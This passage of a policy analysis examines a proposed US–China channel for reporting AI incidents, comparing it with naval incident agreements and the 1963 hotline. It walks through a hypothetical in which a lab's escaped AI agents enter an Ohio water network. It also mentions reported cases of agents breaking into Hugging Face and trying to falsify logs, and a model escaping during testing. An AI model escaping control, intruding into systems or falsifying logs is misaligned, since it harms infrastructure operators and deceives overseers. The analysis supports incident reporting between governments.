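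Without a reporting rule, the laboratory would probably fix the network and tell nobody. A domestic rule gives it two hours to report the incident to a government duty officer. Nothing has broken and the water is safe, so if the threshold for warning the Americans is serious harm, the officer only files the report. If the threshold includes any entry into a water system, the officer has to warn them.

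The warning goes out at 00:40, or 11:40 in Ohio. By then the water company's security contractor has traced the login to a Chinese address, and American officials are discussing whether China is preparing to sabotage the water supply. The message lists the addresses the agents used and the time the laboratory shut them down. American engineers compare this with the water company's records and find that the traffic came from those addresses and stopped at 09:10 Ohio time. An official without technical training could have passed the message on but not checked it.

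The message leaves out details that each side wants to keep private. The laboratory doesn't want to describe its model or explain how the agents escaped, and the Americans don't want to reveal how they traced the login or whether other water companies have the same weakness. Addresses and times are enough for a first check and reveal little about either side.

The two desks could settle this case themselves, and the presidents might read a paragraph about it the next morning. If the agents had entered a network that carries missile warnings, the officer would need authority to send the message directly to the leaders' staff, without waiting for several ministries to approve the wording.

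### Compared with rules for drones at sea

Under the autonomous incidents agreement that CNAS outlined in 2021, one navy could check on radar whether another navy's boat kept its distance. The Ohio engineers can see that the traffic stopped, but not whether somebody ordered it to start. Their evidence is also weaker, because an intruder can disguise where it is connecting from, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify the logs. A state hacking unit could send the same message as cover for a real operation, and the records would look no different.

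Ownership is also simpler at sea, since a navy reports on its own boats and not on a company's agents. With AI, it may sometimes be unclear which government should report. If a Chinese company tests an American model and the model escapes, as Tencent's account of the map app suggests could happen, the tester and the developer are in different countries. Bessent spoke of each side warning the other about incidents involving "its models", which doesn't settle whether the tester's government or the developer's should report.

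The larger difference is that the channel comes with no rules of behaviour for either side. No agreed text requires American or Chinese companies to keep AI agents out of foreign hospitals' computer systems. After an incident, one side can ask what happened, but it can't cite a broken commitment, as the US and Soviet navies could under their 1972 agreement. A yearly meeting would have no rules to review.

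The same week as the Shenzhen summit, Chinese and American officers met in Shanghai and reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for air and sea encounters over the year. They also agreed on an agenda for a 2027 meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

The channel is therefore closer to the 1963 hotline, which also came without rules. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Unlike the September text, however, the 1963 agreement specified who would receive the messages.

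### Whether officials borrowed the idea

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the new US–China dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure. A contributor to a text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warned that rivals who distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. Christopher LaRoche made much the same point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as saying it is "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that an attack was not under way. CNAS raised the same concern about uncrewed boats in 2021.

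The evidence is thinner among officials. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is what a confidence-building measure does, but he is not on record crediting the think-tank proposals, the Political Declaration or the 1972 agreement.

The people involved were different too. Horowitz had carried ideas from CNAS into the Pentagon, but the channel came from a treasury secretary and a vice premier who mostly work together on tariffs. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists faster work on military crisis communications as a separate result of the summit. Officials trying to manage dangerous accidents between rivals would have thought of a hotline without reading any report on military AI, so direct borrowing remains unproven despite the resemblance.

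### Unanswered calls and the case for regular contact

American officials have reason to doubt that China will answer a call in a crisis. In April 2001, after a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, US officials tried for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary about the Chinese balloon that the United States had shot down.

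In both cases the United States asked for a conversation. The AI channel, as Bessent describes it, would mostly work the other way round, with the country whose model misbehaved calling to explain. A government that has just found strange traffic on its water system's network would have good reason to answer. The channel is more likely to fail because nobody calls, whether because a company kept quiet or an official feared embarrassment. American companies have disclosed more of their incidents so far, so the United States might send most of the early alerts and look like the more dangerous country as a result.

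Neither president wants the talks to slow down his own industry. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators argued in July that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared losing the race. McGuire thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. These are good reasons not to expect limits on AI, but weaker reasons to doubt an alert line, which doesn't set either side back in the race.

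The link to trade may be a bigger risk. It probably helped the channel get started, because Bessent and He were already meeting regularly. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. If the tariff talks break down, the AI talks could stop too.

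The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that also works on crisis communications, argued for making contact routine before anything goes wrong. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The paper was published on 25 September, when the summit seemed to have ended without an agreement, hours before the White House announced one.

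Staff who exchanged messages every month would know who was at the other end and how the other side wrote. Monthly messages would also build the record of honest reports that Horowitz wanted from notification. Xiao likewise wanted practical cooperation to continue alongside competition, and Triolo thought a channel could stay useful when relations were tense.

Sisson expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of CSET suggested starting with how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Other experts told VOA that a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would count as a success. The two governments could begin with the Hugging Face and Tencent cases, which are already public, and compare what each would have told the other.
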